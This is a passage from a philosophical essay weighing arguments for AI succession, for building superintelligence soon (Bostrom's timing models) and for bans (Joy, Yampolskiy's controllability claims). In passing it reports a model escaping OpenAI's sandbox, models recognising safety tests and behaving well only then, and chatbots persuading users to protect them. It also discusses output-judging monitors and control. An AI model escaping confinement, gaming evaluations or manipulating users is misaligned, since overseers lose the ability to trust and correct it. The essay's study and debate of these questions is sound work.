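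In Isaacson's version, Musk answered that he was pro-human. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended that position in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He agreed that human beings have no special importance to the universe, but added that nothing else does either, because the universe has no point of view. Whatever matters has to matter to someone, and the people doing moral philosophy are human. Williams also thought the comparison with racism was poor, because racists usually feel they need a further justification, such as a claim about intelligence, whereas people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason to help a stranger.

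Williams imagined wise, fair-minded visitors from another planet who conclude that things here will never improve until humans are gone. If their reasoning is sound, an impartial person ought to help them. Williams thought people could reasonably refuse, and that anyone who helped the visitors would also be taking a side.

Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) uses a similar case, in which an alien fleet comes to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would fight for the humans. Alexander's own reason is the rights to life, liberty and property rather than loyalty, and he says he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace people by force. His objection therefore largely doesn't apply to peaceful succession, whereas on Williams's view people would still have a reason to want human descendants.

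Shiller regards attachment to one's species as a bias like attachment to one's sex or race. Williams has a good reply, but loyalty has limits. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but she may not steal the stranger's dinner to give her child a treat. Williams's argument therefore supports people who want humanity to continue, but it doesn't justify mistreating conscious machines. Who counts as "our side" is also unclear. If people are loyal to a history and a set of projects more than to a body, machines that carried those on might qualify, which is roughly what Moravec meant by calling them humanity's children.

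Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, takes as an axiom that the future should stay human. He argues that the further future beings depart from us, the less our moral judgments apply to them. Killing a person is terrible, but it is hard to say what killing would mean for a digital mind that can make endless copies of itself. This is a problem for the third step, which needs a common standard for comparing the two futures. But if people cannot judge such a future, they also cannot say it would be worse, so Hoel's point supports caution more than permanent refusal.

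### Better lives

For the second step, Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness. He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human failings. Evolution shaped people to survive rather than to be happy, so they age, want things they cannot have and treat one another cruelly. They also need a lot of farmland.

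Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion people with an average well-being of 6 on some scale, or 20 billion artificial creatures with an average of 9. On an impersonal view, outcomes are judged by the total good they contain, no matter who enjoys it. The second future is then three times as good, with a total of 180 billion rather than 60 billion. The numbers are made up, but the machines' total would be higher with any numbers that fit Shiller's assumptions.

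Shiller considers the objection that struggle and imperfection give life its depth. He replies that, if so, designers could give artificial creatures whatever amount of imperfection is best for them, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly that amount by luck. Others may object that human variety is valuable in itself. He answers that artificial creatures could vary more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain for the sake of diversity.

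Shiller has more trouble answering the suggestion that people should improve themselves instead. He replies that building new minds without human faults would be easier than removing the faults from existing ones. That was a reasonable guess in 2017, but today's models learn from human writing, which is full of human vices, and the escape that led to OpenAI's September pause suggests that developers cannot yet count on training bad behaviour out of them. His second assumption may still come true, but it now looks harder to meet than it did then.

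Shiller's first assumption depends on machines being conscious, which he says he cannot properly defend. He does sketch an argument that engineers are learning to reproduce what neurons do, and that people already infer that animals have experiences because they behave as we do for similar reasons. The inference is weaker for current AI models because a language model, unlike a yelping dog, has read millions of descriptions of pain and could produce the right words whether or not it felt anything. Alexander adds that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, note that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems might soon be sentient. If sentience is what gives a being moral standing, they write, the interests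 of AI systems might even outweigh human ones.

Daniel Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj, thinks machines should succeed us only if they are conscious. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes his idea of a "worthy successor", a being so capable and so valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. It would also have to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of experience. In a series of interviews that includes *Joscha Bach*, Faggella asks AI researchers how to define and create such a successor.

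These conditions rule out handing the future to whichever machine wins. They may still be too weak, because a conscious being that keeps growing in power could be cruel. The creatures Shiller describes would also be caring and respectful, and a successor without those qualities would be a poor choice even if its own life were excellent.

### Two successors, one of them empty

Imagine two equally capable machine civilisations. They prove the same theorems, write the same novels and run the same industries, and in both cases humanity dwindles peacefully over the centuries. The first has a rich inner life, but the second experiences nothing, so it writes novels about grief without ever having felt it.

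| View | Successor with rich experience | Successor with none |
|---|---|---|
| Shiller, judging by well-being | Better than a human future if its lives go better | Contains no well-being, so far worse than a human future |
| Faggella | Worthy if it also keeps developing | Unworthy |
| Alexander | Potentially acceptable if it does not use force | A loss, perhaps a total one |
| Williams | Not our kind, though people may care how it fares | Not our kind, with nobody there to care about |
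| De Garis, judging by processing speed | Worth up to 10³⁶ human beings | Worth exactly as much |

The last row is a good reason to reject de Garis's measure. The other verdicts are more alike than the conclusions drawn from them. All four give people a reason to prefer the first successor to the second, so even defenders of succession should want to know which one they would get.

An outside observer could not distinguish a conscious civilisation from one that behaved identically but had no experience. Asking would not help, because both would give the same answers. A future theory might settle the matter by identifying which kinds of processing produce experience, but researchers have not agreed on one yet. A successor could also be conscious and miserable, which would be worse than one that felt nothing.

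Suppose there is a 40% chance that the artificial creatures are conscious, and that they add nothing to the total if they are not. Using the earlier numbers, replacing humanity straight away has an expected total of 0.4 × 180 = 72 billion, against 60 billion for keeping the human population. Someone who cared only about the expected total would therefore replace humanity, despite a 60% chance of leaving a world in which nobody experiences anything.

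If people waited until they knew whether the creatures were conscious, and went ahead only if they were, the expected total would be 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 60 = 108 billion. Better lives would go unlived during the wait, but if the future lasts a thousand generations, a delay of one generation would lose less than a thousandth of the total. So even on a strict impersonal view, it is better to find out first. Shiller thinks it very reasonable to believe that nobody can ever find out. In that case, this calculation gives no reason to wait, and the choice remains a gamble.

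### The people who already exist

Shiller argues that we should let machines succeed us because that future would be better. This inference relies on a rule he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, under which people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are.

Shiller defends this claim by comparing it with the common belief that it would be wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small gain, for example by heating the climate. Climate policy affects how people live and when they have children, and therefore which children are born. Most of the people who suffer from the heat would never have existed under a different policy, so the policy has not made them worse off. If it is still wrong, Shiller argues, that must be because it leads to a future with less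 well-being than another choice would have produced, which is also the result of failing to improve the future.

One reply is that we owe future people good lives but not the best possible lives. Severe warming could push many lives below that standard, while continuing the human population need not. On this view, causing such warming would be wrong, but we would not have to let machines replace us. The weakness of this reply is that it gives no reason to make a good life better, and most parents think they have a reason to do that for their children.

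People who take a person-affecting view can reject the principle altogether. They hold that an outcome is better only if it is better for particular people, usually those who already exist, so a machine that is never built loses nothing. But then the people who suffer from the heated climate have no complaint either, and Shiller thinks few of his critics will accept that.

The most common moral objection to succession is that greater total well-being does not justify killing people who already exist. Killing a contented man to make room for two happier ones would be murder. Shiller agrees, and rules out both force and suicide. The objection is decisive against the view that Musk attributes to Page, but it does not apply to voluntary succession.

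Voluntary replacement would be slow and might never be completed. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and a population of 8 billion would take about 23 generations, or nearly 700 years, to fall below a thousand. But not every couple would agree to this. Shiller allows that people may have a right to choose what kind of children they have, and those who wanted large human families would leave more descendants than those who did not. If parents pass on their wish for children even partly, humanity might shrink for a while and then grow again. Completing the replacement would then take coercion, which Shiller excludes. Without it, artificial creatures and a human population would share the Earth, a future that many people who would never accept extinction could accept.

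His condition that succession do little harm also matters, because many people would find it a serious harm to know that humanity was ending, even if they lived comfortably. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that our lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue after we die, and that artificial offspring could provide this continuation. This would reassure only people who thought the offspring were enough like them.

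### Inevitability

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that succession is going to happen. He told people to prepare for it rather than fear it in "AI Succession", a talk in Shanghai in 2023, and set out his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for the whole of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should run.
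2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AIs or AI-enhanced people will succeed present-day humanity. All four steps of his argument are predictions, and none implies that the outcome is good. Doctors are not wrong to delay death just because everyone eventually dies. The argument also depends only on ability, so if it supported welcoming the conscious successor in the thought experiment, it would also support welcoming the one that is not conscious. Page's reported remark that the best would win has the same flaw, because the winner of a competition for resources is only the best at getting resources.

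Sutton sometimes moves straight from the claim that AI is inevitable to the claim that we should welcome it. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says that in that case people should embrace it. That conclusion requires a claim about value, and elsewhere he offers some. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, by Rifat, reports that Sutton argued at a Toronto conference in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. Sutton has also compared AIs to children, whom parents guide but eventually let go. These are real arguments for succession, but they face the same objections as Shiller's, and those objections would still apply if succession were inevitable.

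If succession were inevitable, efforts to stop it would be a waste, and people would do better to influence when it came and what the successors were like. But Sutton's advice makes his prediction more likely to come true. The first step in his argument is that humanity cannot act together, yet he also urges people not to try to control AI centrally. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* describes a speech in which he recommends "decentralized cooperation" between people or machines with different goals. If enough people reject that advice, the first step could turn out to be false.

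### Why the idea spreads

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks such ideas are popular more for psychological reasons than because of the arguments for them. Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) starts from the discomfort of people who build AI while knowing the arguments that it could destroy humanity. They want to think of themselves as good, the prospect of becoming obsolete makes them sad, and they have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually improves life. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves this discomfort, because they can then see themselves as heroes on the right side of history.

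On this account, the belief can arise without anyone designing it, as people recombine existing ideas such as contempt for human cruelty, the fight against racism, and talk of destiny. The combinations that relieve the most discomfort spread furthest. Kulveit adds that AI models may now help spread these combinations, since chatbots that claim to be conscious can persuade users to protect them.

The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit offers only examples, with no measurements. He claims the discomfort is strongest among people close to AI development, which researchers could test. If the discomfort drives the belief, surveys should find more successionists inside frontier labs than among equally well-informed people elsewhere.

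Even if this explanation were confirmed, it would not show that the belief is false. A commenter on Kulveit's post pointed out that one could tell a similar story about people who fear AI, since they may enjoy feeling that they possess a momentous secret. Kulveit replied that ethics and long-range forecasting are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses. His reply is a reason to give little weight to the mere fact that some AI developers believe in succession, but Shiller's premises still need to be examined. Shiller also offers a psychological explanation for why people resist those premises.

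Kulveit calls successionism "false and dangerous", and one of his objections does not depend on psychology. He says its defenders argue that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treat this as support for the much bolder claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody intervenes would be good. Shiller's argument supports only the first claim. It applies when designers know their creatures are conscious and have made them happy and kind, and no lab in 2026 can do either.

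## The case for building soon, for the sake of people now alive

Even people who don't want machines to replace humanity may want superintelligence soon, because it might keep them alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from illness and old age. If superintelligent machines could find cures, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of deaths that could have been prevented.

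The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out this case in the most detail. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped persuade many people that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and he still thinks it could. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a recent book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. But Bostrom (2026) replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building it to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. A patient with severe coronary disease is unlikely to die on any given day, but the risk adds up. An operation might kill the patient at once or give them many more years. It may be worth waiting for a better surgeon, though not for too long.

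He takes the person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad because it would kill about eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations does not make it worse.

### The break-even risk

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let P be the chance that launching kills everyone, L₁ the average number of years people would have left if it went well, and L₀ the number they would have left without it. Launching raises life expectancy if

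(1 − P) × L₁ > L₀, or P < 1 − L₀/L₁.

He uses 40 years for L₀, roughly the difference between world life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). For L₁, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

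If launching a superintelligent machine had a 96% chance of killing everyone at once and a 4% chance of giving people an average of 1,400 more years, their remaining life expectancy would be 0.04 × 1,400 = 56 years. That is still higher than the 40 years they would have if nobody launched one.

When a critic took the model to imply that a 97% risk is acceptable, Bostrom replied that this would be a highly misleading way to put it. The figure means only that, under the model's assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%. The model ignores how the gains and losses fall on different people, counts the thousandth year of life as much as the next one, and leaves out the option of waiting. A patient who could have the same operation next year at half the risk should not have it today merely because it is better than no operation.

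The figure also depends heavily on L₁. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. Most people would still find that risk shocking, but it is well below many estimates of the danger from superintelligence.

### How long to wait

In the next model, developers can delay the launch while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. He also assumes that until launch, people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year, which gives them 40 more years on average. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than it raises people's risk of dying before launch.

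Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. In the first year, waiting cuts the risk by 5 percentage points. The cost is a 2.5% chance of dying during the year, but this only matters if the launch would have succeeded, so it is worth about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly better. After nine years the risk is down to about 19%, and another year would remove only about 2 points. By then the launch would probably succeed, so the cost of waiting has risen to about 2 points as well, and it is time to launch. The exact rule is

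t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the starting risk, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk decays, 0.105 in this example. It gives a wait of 9.4 years. People could then expect about 910 more years on average, against 700 if developers launched at once.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, waiting the first year would gain half a percentage point and lose more than one, so under the rule it would be best to launch immediately, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone. If the risk fell by 90% a year, most of the safety work would be done in 1.7 years.

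Assuming a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year makes these waits too short. At that rate, about 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the 62 million that Bostrom's daily figure implies. People have about 40 years left on average, but most are young enough to have little chance of dying in the next decade. Using the actual death rate, about 0.75% a year, raises the best wait in the example from 9.4 years to about 20. Twenty is somewhat too long, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged during the wait, but the corrected wait would still be much longer than 9.4 years.

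### Later years, better years and extra years

Bostrom then adds three cumulative refinements, and the table shows the same example after each one. The waits come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the risks are calculated from those waits.

| What the model counts | Best wait | Risk of catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
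| Life after launch is also twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years are also worth less and less | 8.4 years | 21% |

The 3% discount represents a preference for having good things sooner. It changes the wait by only two years but has a large effect on the simplest model. A year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as this year, so an expected 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 is worth about 18. The break-even risk for launching now, compared with never, falls to 44% from the original 97%, which holds only if people care about the year 3000 as much as about next year.

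If life after launch is twice as good, the break-even risk rises back to 72%. But in the example, it is never right to launch at once when the risk is above 34%, no matter how good life would be afterwards. The better that life would be, the more valuable it is to have a chance to improve the odds of living to see it.

The last refinement takes into account that ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Bostrom takes his curve for the value of a lifespan from research in health economics. On it, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. The curve may still overvalue long lives. Based on the curve alone, a person with 40 years left should accept a coin flip between dying now and living for another 102. Bostrom says that few people would flip a coin to double their remaining years, and probably few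 would do it for two and a half times as many. If the 3% discount is also applied, no lifespan is long enough to make the flip worthwhile unless life also gets better. So at high levels of risk, the argument depends heavily on the assumption that life will get better.

### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar gamble in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his model, AI speeds up economic growth, but each year of using it carries the same small chance of extinction, and society chooses how many years to use it. According to Bostrom's summary, the best number of years depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

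Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year, and people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times as high, and the chance of extinction along the way would be 33%.

Now suppose that each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk of extinction is about 4%. Well-being could never rise more than a sixth above today's level, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above 14%. Economists often find that people's choices about money imply that the gains shrink at least this fast, in which case growth alone is not a good enough reason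 to risk extinction.

Jones finds that the tolerable risk is much greater if AI also reduces mortality. A rich person gains little from consuming more, but would still value another year to enjoy what they already have. So for people now alive, the argument for taking large risks rests mainly on longer and healthier lives, and hardly at all on economic growth.

### Priority for the worst off

People who are old or seriously ill have less reason to wait than others. In the running example, with a 50% risk of catastrophe, Bostrom's formula implies that a person who can expect only eight more years should want an immediate launch, while someone who can expect 60 more should prefer to wait almost 13 years. By then, the first person would have only about a one in five chance of being alive.

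Bostrom argues that poor and unhappy people should also want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Many moral views give extra weight to helping the worst off. If policy does the same, he says, the best launch date is earlier.

One objection is that society should perhaps mainly protect the young, because a person who dies at 25 has missed most of a life, while a person of 80 has had a full one. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because old people are so often sick and lonely, which superintelligent medicine might change. He also cites Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a year of life they would give up for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up at most a month.

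That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show that they would risk everyone else's. Bostrom notes that grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren. He thinks this roughly cancels out, since young people also love their grandparents and may want to hurry for their sake. But a grandparent who dies during a delay dies at about the age everyone expected, whereas a failed launch would kill the grandchild as well.

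### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of general intelligence, then pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the real system, because they could test it under controlled conditions and use its own abilities to help. They would soon solve the easiest problems, so he thinks the pause should be short.

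In one of Bostrom's scenarios, such a system is five years away, launching it immediately would carry a 50% risk, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, leaving 39% when the system is ready. For about the next four months, research proceeds at a rate that would remove 70% of the risk in a year, and the risk falls to 27%. Over the following year it falls by a quarter, to 20%. Progress then slows to 5% a year again, and launching becomes the best choice under the model. If developers could skip the first five years, the best choice would be to do so, take the same pause of about 16 months, and launch at a risk of 26%.

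The advice to hurry depends on these assumed rates and on the danger beginning only at launch. Bostrom admits there may be no single moment of launch, but he treats the testing period as safe in his models. The model that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox in September was still inside the company at the time. If a much more capable system could do the same, building it quickly would be dangerous even before launch.

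He also models safety tests, assuming that a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would fail a test 20% of the time. A system that recognised the test and behaved well during it would fail less often. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström points to growing evidence that current models are beginning to recognise when they are being tested. A run of passes by such a system might persuade developers to launch too early.

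### How a pause could backfire

Even a pause of the right length could do harm if governments or companies handled it badly. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. If the pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help most. Work might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes if the rules exempted national security. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended, leaving people no time to adjust. Enforcing the pause might require so much control that it pushed the world towards totalitarianism.

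He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they would have a personal reason to wait a little longer, and so would their successors.

For these reasons Bostrom thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading developer uses up part of its lead over its rivals. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But it may be too short to matter, since he puts current leads at a few months and the pause in his scenario lasts 16 months. If the United States and China were about even, he thinks they might gain time by agreeing to suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

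The list is a useful warning, but Bostrom assigns no probabilities to its items, and some of them make others less likely. A pause that drives development to other countries, for example, is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban. Several items are also reasons to design a pause well rather than to avoid one. Some delay is usually best in Bostrom's own models, and he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

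### If future generations count

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom took an impersonal view and put safety far ahead of speed. If humanity survives and spreads through space, an enormous number of people could live good lives over billions of years. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, and a delay only some of them. If the future lasts a billion years, waiting 10 million years would use up 1% of it, so the wait would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

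That paper also considered a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, in a passage that Reflective Disequilibrium's *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) quotes. According to the blog post, speed matters more on that version because existing people could share in the great future only if they lived long enough to benefit from life extension. They might then live for a very long time, or think so fast that they had several years' worth of experience in one year.

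In the running example, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, someone who cared about a billion-year future should wait about 170 years. But that assumes nothing else could destroy humanity during the wait. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the one-off risk of superintelligence against such background dangers. If those dangers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, the best wait would be about 38 years, and the risk at launch would be just under 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more risk, so a new safety technique might persuade a selfish developer to launch while the risk is still far too high for everyone else.

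On both views, it is therefore better to wait when the risk is 50%. The views differ when the risk is 19%, because existing people would gain on average from a launch, while someone who counts future generations would wait until the risk fell to about 1%.

Few people hold either view in its pure form, and a little concern for the future makes a large difference. If existing people were willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for later generations, they would wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Life expectancy changes slowly around its peak, so waiting for a much safer launch reduces it relatively little. Bostrom planned an impersonal analysis to go with the paper but set it aside, and says it may never get done.

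### Häggström's criticism

Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, is appalled by Bostrom's paper. He calls its restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer any complaint about recklessness by saying he only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving one without that restriction for a future that may never come.

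Bostrom has replied to similar complaints that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may still be part of a more complicated truth, and that the parts are worth examining separately. This is a fair defence of the research, since philosophers often trace the consequences of views they do not hold, but it is a weaker defence of the presentation, because the paper states that surgery is the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only if future generations do not matter. When a critic predicted that people would quote the slogans and forget the qualifications, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

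Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He doubts that an ordinary person, offered a life of a thousand years, would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030. People also want humanity to continue, and living longer themselves doesn't satisfy that wish. Bostrom could reply that people often misjudge their own interests. Häggström answers that overriding their wishes to expose them to a large risk of death would be a strange kind of paternalism.

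Häggström's point about preferences is strong, though he guesses what people would say rather than giving evidence. He also feared that the paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead at full speed. Amodei has since asked for a legal limit on how fast AI may improve itself, so in that respect the fear has not come true so far.

### One operation for everybody

A heart patient can refuse surgery without affecting anyone else's heart, but superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who had refused it. Häggström complains that Bostrom does not mention consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Bostrom has answered that the patient in his analogy does make the final decision, and that his analysis is meant to inform whoever decides. This leaves open who is entitled to decide, which a later section discusses.

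The analogy is also too favourable because a surgeon can tell the patient how many earlier patients survived, whereas nobody has launched a superintelligence before. The risk in Bostrom's formulas is therefore a matter of judgment, and experts' estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty.

A footnote in Bostrom's paper raises a further problem by letting P stand for the share of people who would die at launch instead of the chance that everybody dies. In the simplest model, a 90% chance of extinction is then equivalent to a launch that is certain to kill 90% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Most people would call the second plan mass murder. But it would leave survivors who could have children and carry on human history, so anyone who cares about the future should think the first plan worse. Bostrom replies that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing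 technology to advance, and that the lottery would treat its victims and survivors very unequally. Those are reasons to condemn the lottery, but they don't make gambling with everyone's life more acceptable.

### Would people really live for 1,400 years?

No medicine has come close to stopping human ageing, but doubts that a superintelligence would do so have little effect in the simplest model. Suppose a successful superintelligence has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 more years of life, and a 90% chance of giving them 60. They would then have 194 more years on average, and the break-even risk would still be 79%. A small chance of an enormous gain dominates the average, which is why people are right to distrust averages as a guide to what they should risk.

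A bigger difficulty is that the treatment might not reach everyone. If a successful launch gave 1,400 years to a tenth of humanity and left everyone else with 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%. But at that risk, the life expectancy of the nine tenths who received nothing would fall from 40 years to about 9. Bostrom discusses how the old and the poor differ in what they stand to gain, but his models always give the long lives to everyone. The models also treat a failed launch as death, which leaves out worse outcomes in which people survive under the control of a cruel machine or of a cruel person who commands one.

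People might also be able to live much longer without superintelligence, because less capable AI might help biologists slow ageing. Bostrom accepts that this would change the calculation considerably. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it. He thinks less capable AI is unlikely to reduce mortality greatly in a short time, partly because new treatments must go through long clinical trials. But he doesn't estimate how likely such reductions are over the next few decades, although he models the progress of safety research in detail. Someone who wants superintelligence mainly to live longer has good reason to ask for that estimate before accepting a one in five chance that it kills everyone.

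## The case for a ban, for good or until conditions are met

Some people who call for a ban on superintelligence want it to be permanent, because they think no safe way of building it exists or because they want people to stay in charge whatever the machines could offer. Others want a ban that could be lifted later, because nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. The two groups can sign the same petitions without noticing that they disagree. The disagreement would become clear only if researchers found a design that nearly every expert trusted and the public wanted, since the second group would then support lifting the ban and the first would still oppose it.

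### Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for giving up the technology. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) expected intelligent robots to become possible by about 2030. He was just as worried about engineered viruses and nanomachines. All three could copy themselves, so one accident or attack might spread without limit. Building them would also take only knowledge, not rare materials such as uranium.

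Joy considered two other ways to escape the danger. People might settle other planets, but most would stay behind, and the danger could follow those who left. They might also build defences, such as a shield of nanomachines that destroyed dangerous ones, but a shield that powerful could attack living things, much as an immune system can attack its own body. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

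Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would have armed America's enemies. AI models are also expensive to develop and cheap to copy. But the United States gave up little because it kept its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons while secretly running a large programme of its own. Joy also saw that AI would be harder to police because it has so many commercial uses. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, and he wrote that the difficulty of doing so makes it harder to verify that people have stopped. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published within weeks, called his ideas about relinquishment "unrealistic".

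Joy was pessimistic mainly because he had struggled for decades in his own career to make software reliable, and he thought people overrated their ability to design things. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that a safe superintelligence is impossible.

### What Yampolskiy proves

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes that stronger claim. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody will ever find a controllable design for a superintelligence because there is none to find. He relies on five main premises:

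1. No general test can tell whether a program is safe.
2. People cannot predict what a machine smarter than all of them will do.
3. Every form of control sacrifices either safety or control.
4. A less intelligent being cannot control a more intelligent one for ever.
5. Where the danger is extinction, partial safety is not enough.

Only premise 1 is a theorem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, derive it from Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. If someone had a perfect harm checker, they could take any harmless program and add an instruction at the end that makes it hurt people. The combined program would do harm only if the original program finished, so checking it for harm would reveal whether the original ever stops. No program can do that in every case, so a perfect harm checker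 is impossible.

The theorem rules out a checker that works on every possible program, but developers need to check only the one they have built. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program for adding two numbers is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. But a laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and its owner can still decide which ones it runs.

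In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that engineers should build AI from parts they have already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), also describes a "judge" program that inspects each of a model's outputs and replaces any bad one with a harmless one. As long as the model always finishes running, nothing the judge rejects can get out. A judge that checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1 is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every plan that would harm humanity. So nobody yet knows whether a provably safe superintelligence could be built.

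To support premise 2, Yampolskiy argues that anyone who could predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent. This argument shows at most that nobody could predict all of its decisions. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion program's moves but can predict that it will win and make only legal moves. Control might require only predictions of that kind, such as that the machine will shut down when told to.

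He illustrates premise 3 with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops at once, in the middle of the motorway. Under "implicit" control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under "aligned" control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under "delegated" control, it doesn't wait for an order and drives to the gym because it thinks the passenger needs exercise. The trade-off is real, since a car that uses more judgment leaves fewer decisions to the passenger. But his proof that explicit control must fail is weak. He imagines giving the machine the order "Disobey!", which it can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction, but a soldier given the same order would be confused and still under control.

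Premise 4 is a conjecture. Yampolskiy is right that there seems to be no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely, but nobody has yet been able to try this with a superintelligence they designed.

Premise 5 matters most if the controls have to last. If the controls on a superintelligence had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of failure within a thousand years would be 63%. At one in a million a year, it would be 0.1%. Much therefore depends on how small engineers could make the risk, which we cannot determine from the theorem about harm checkers.

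In 2020 Yampolskiy recommended more safety research and said people should consider moratoriums and partial bans. By 2024 he was going further. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, his publisher's announcement of a book, reports his warning that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. For someone who thinks such proof cannot exist, this condition amounts to a permanent ban.

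### Staying in charge

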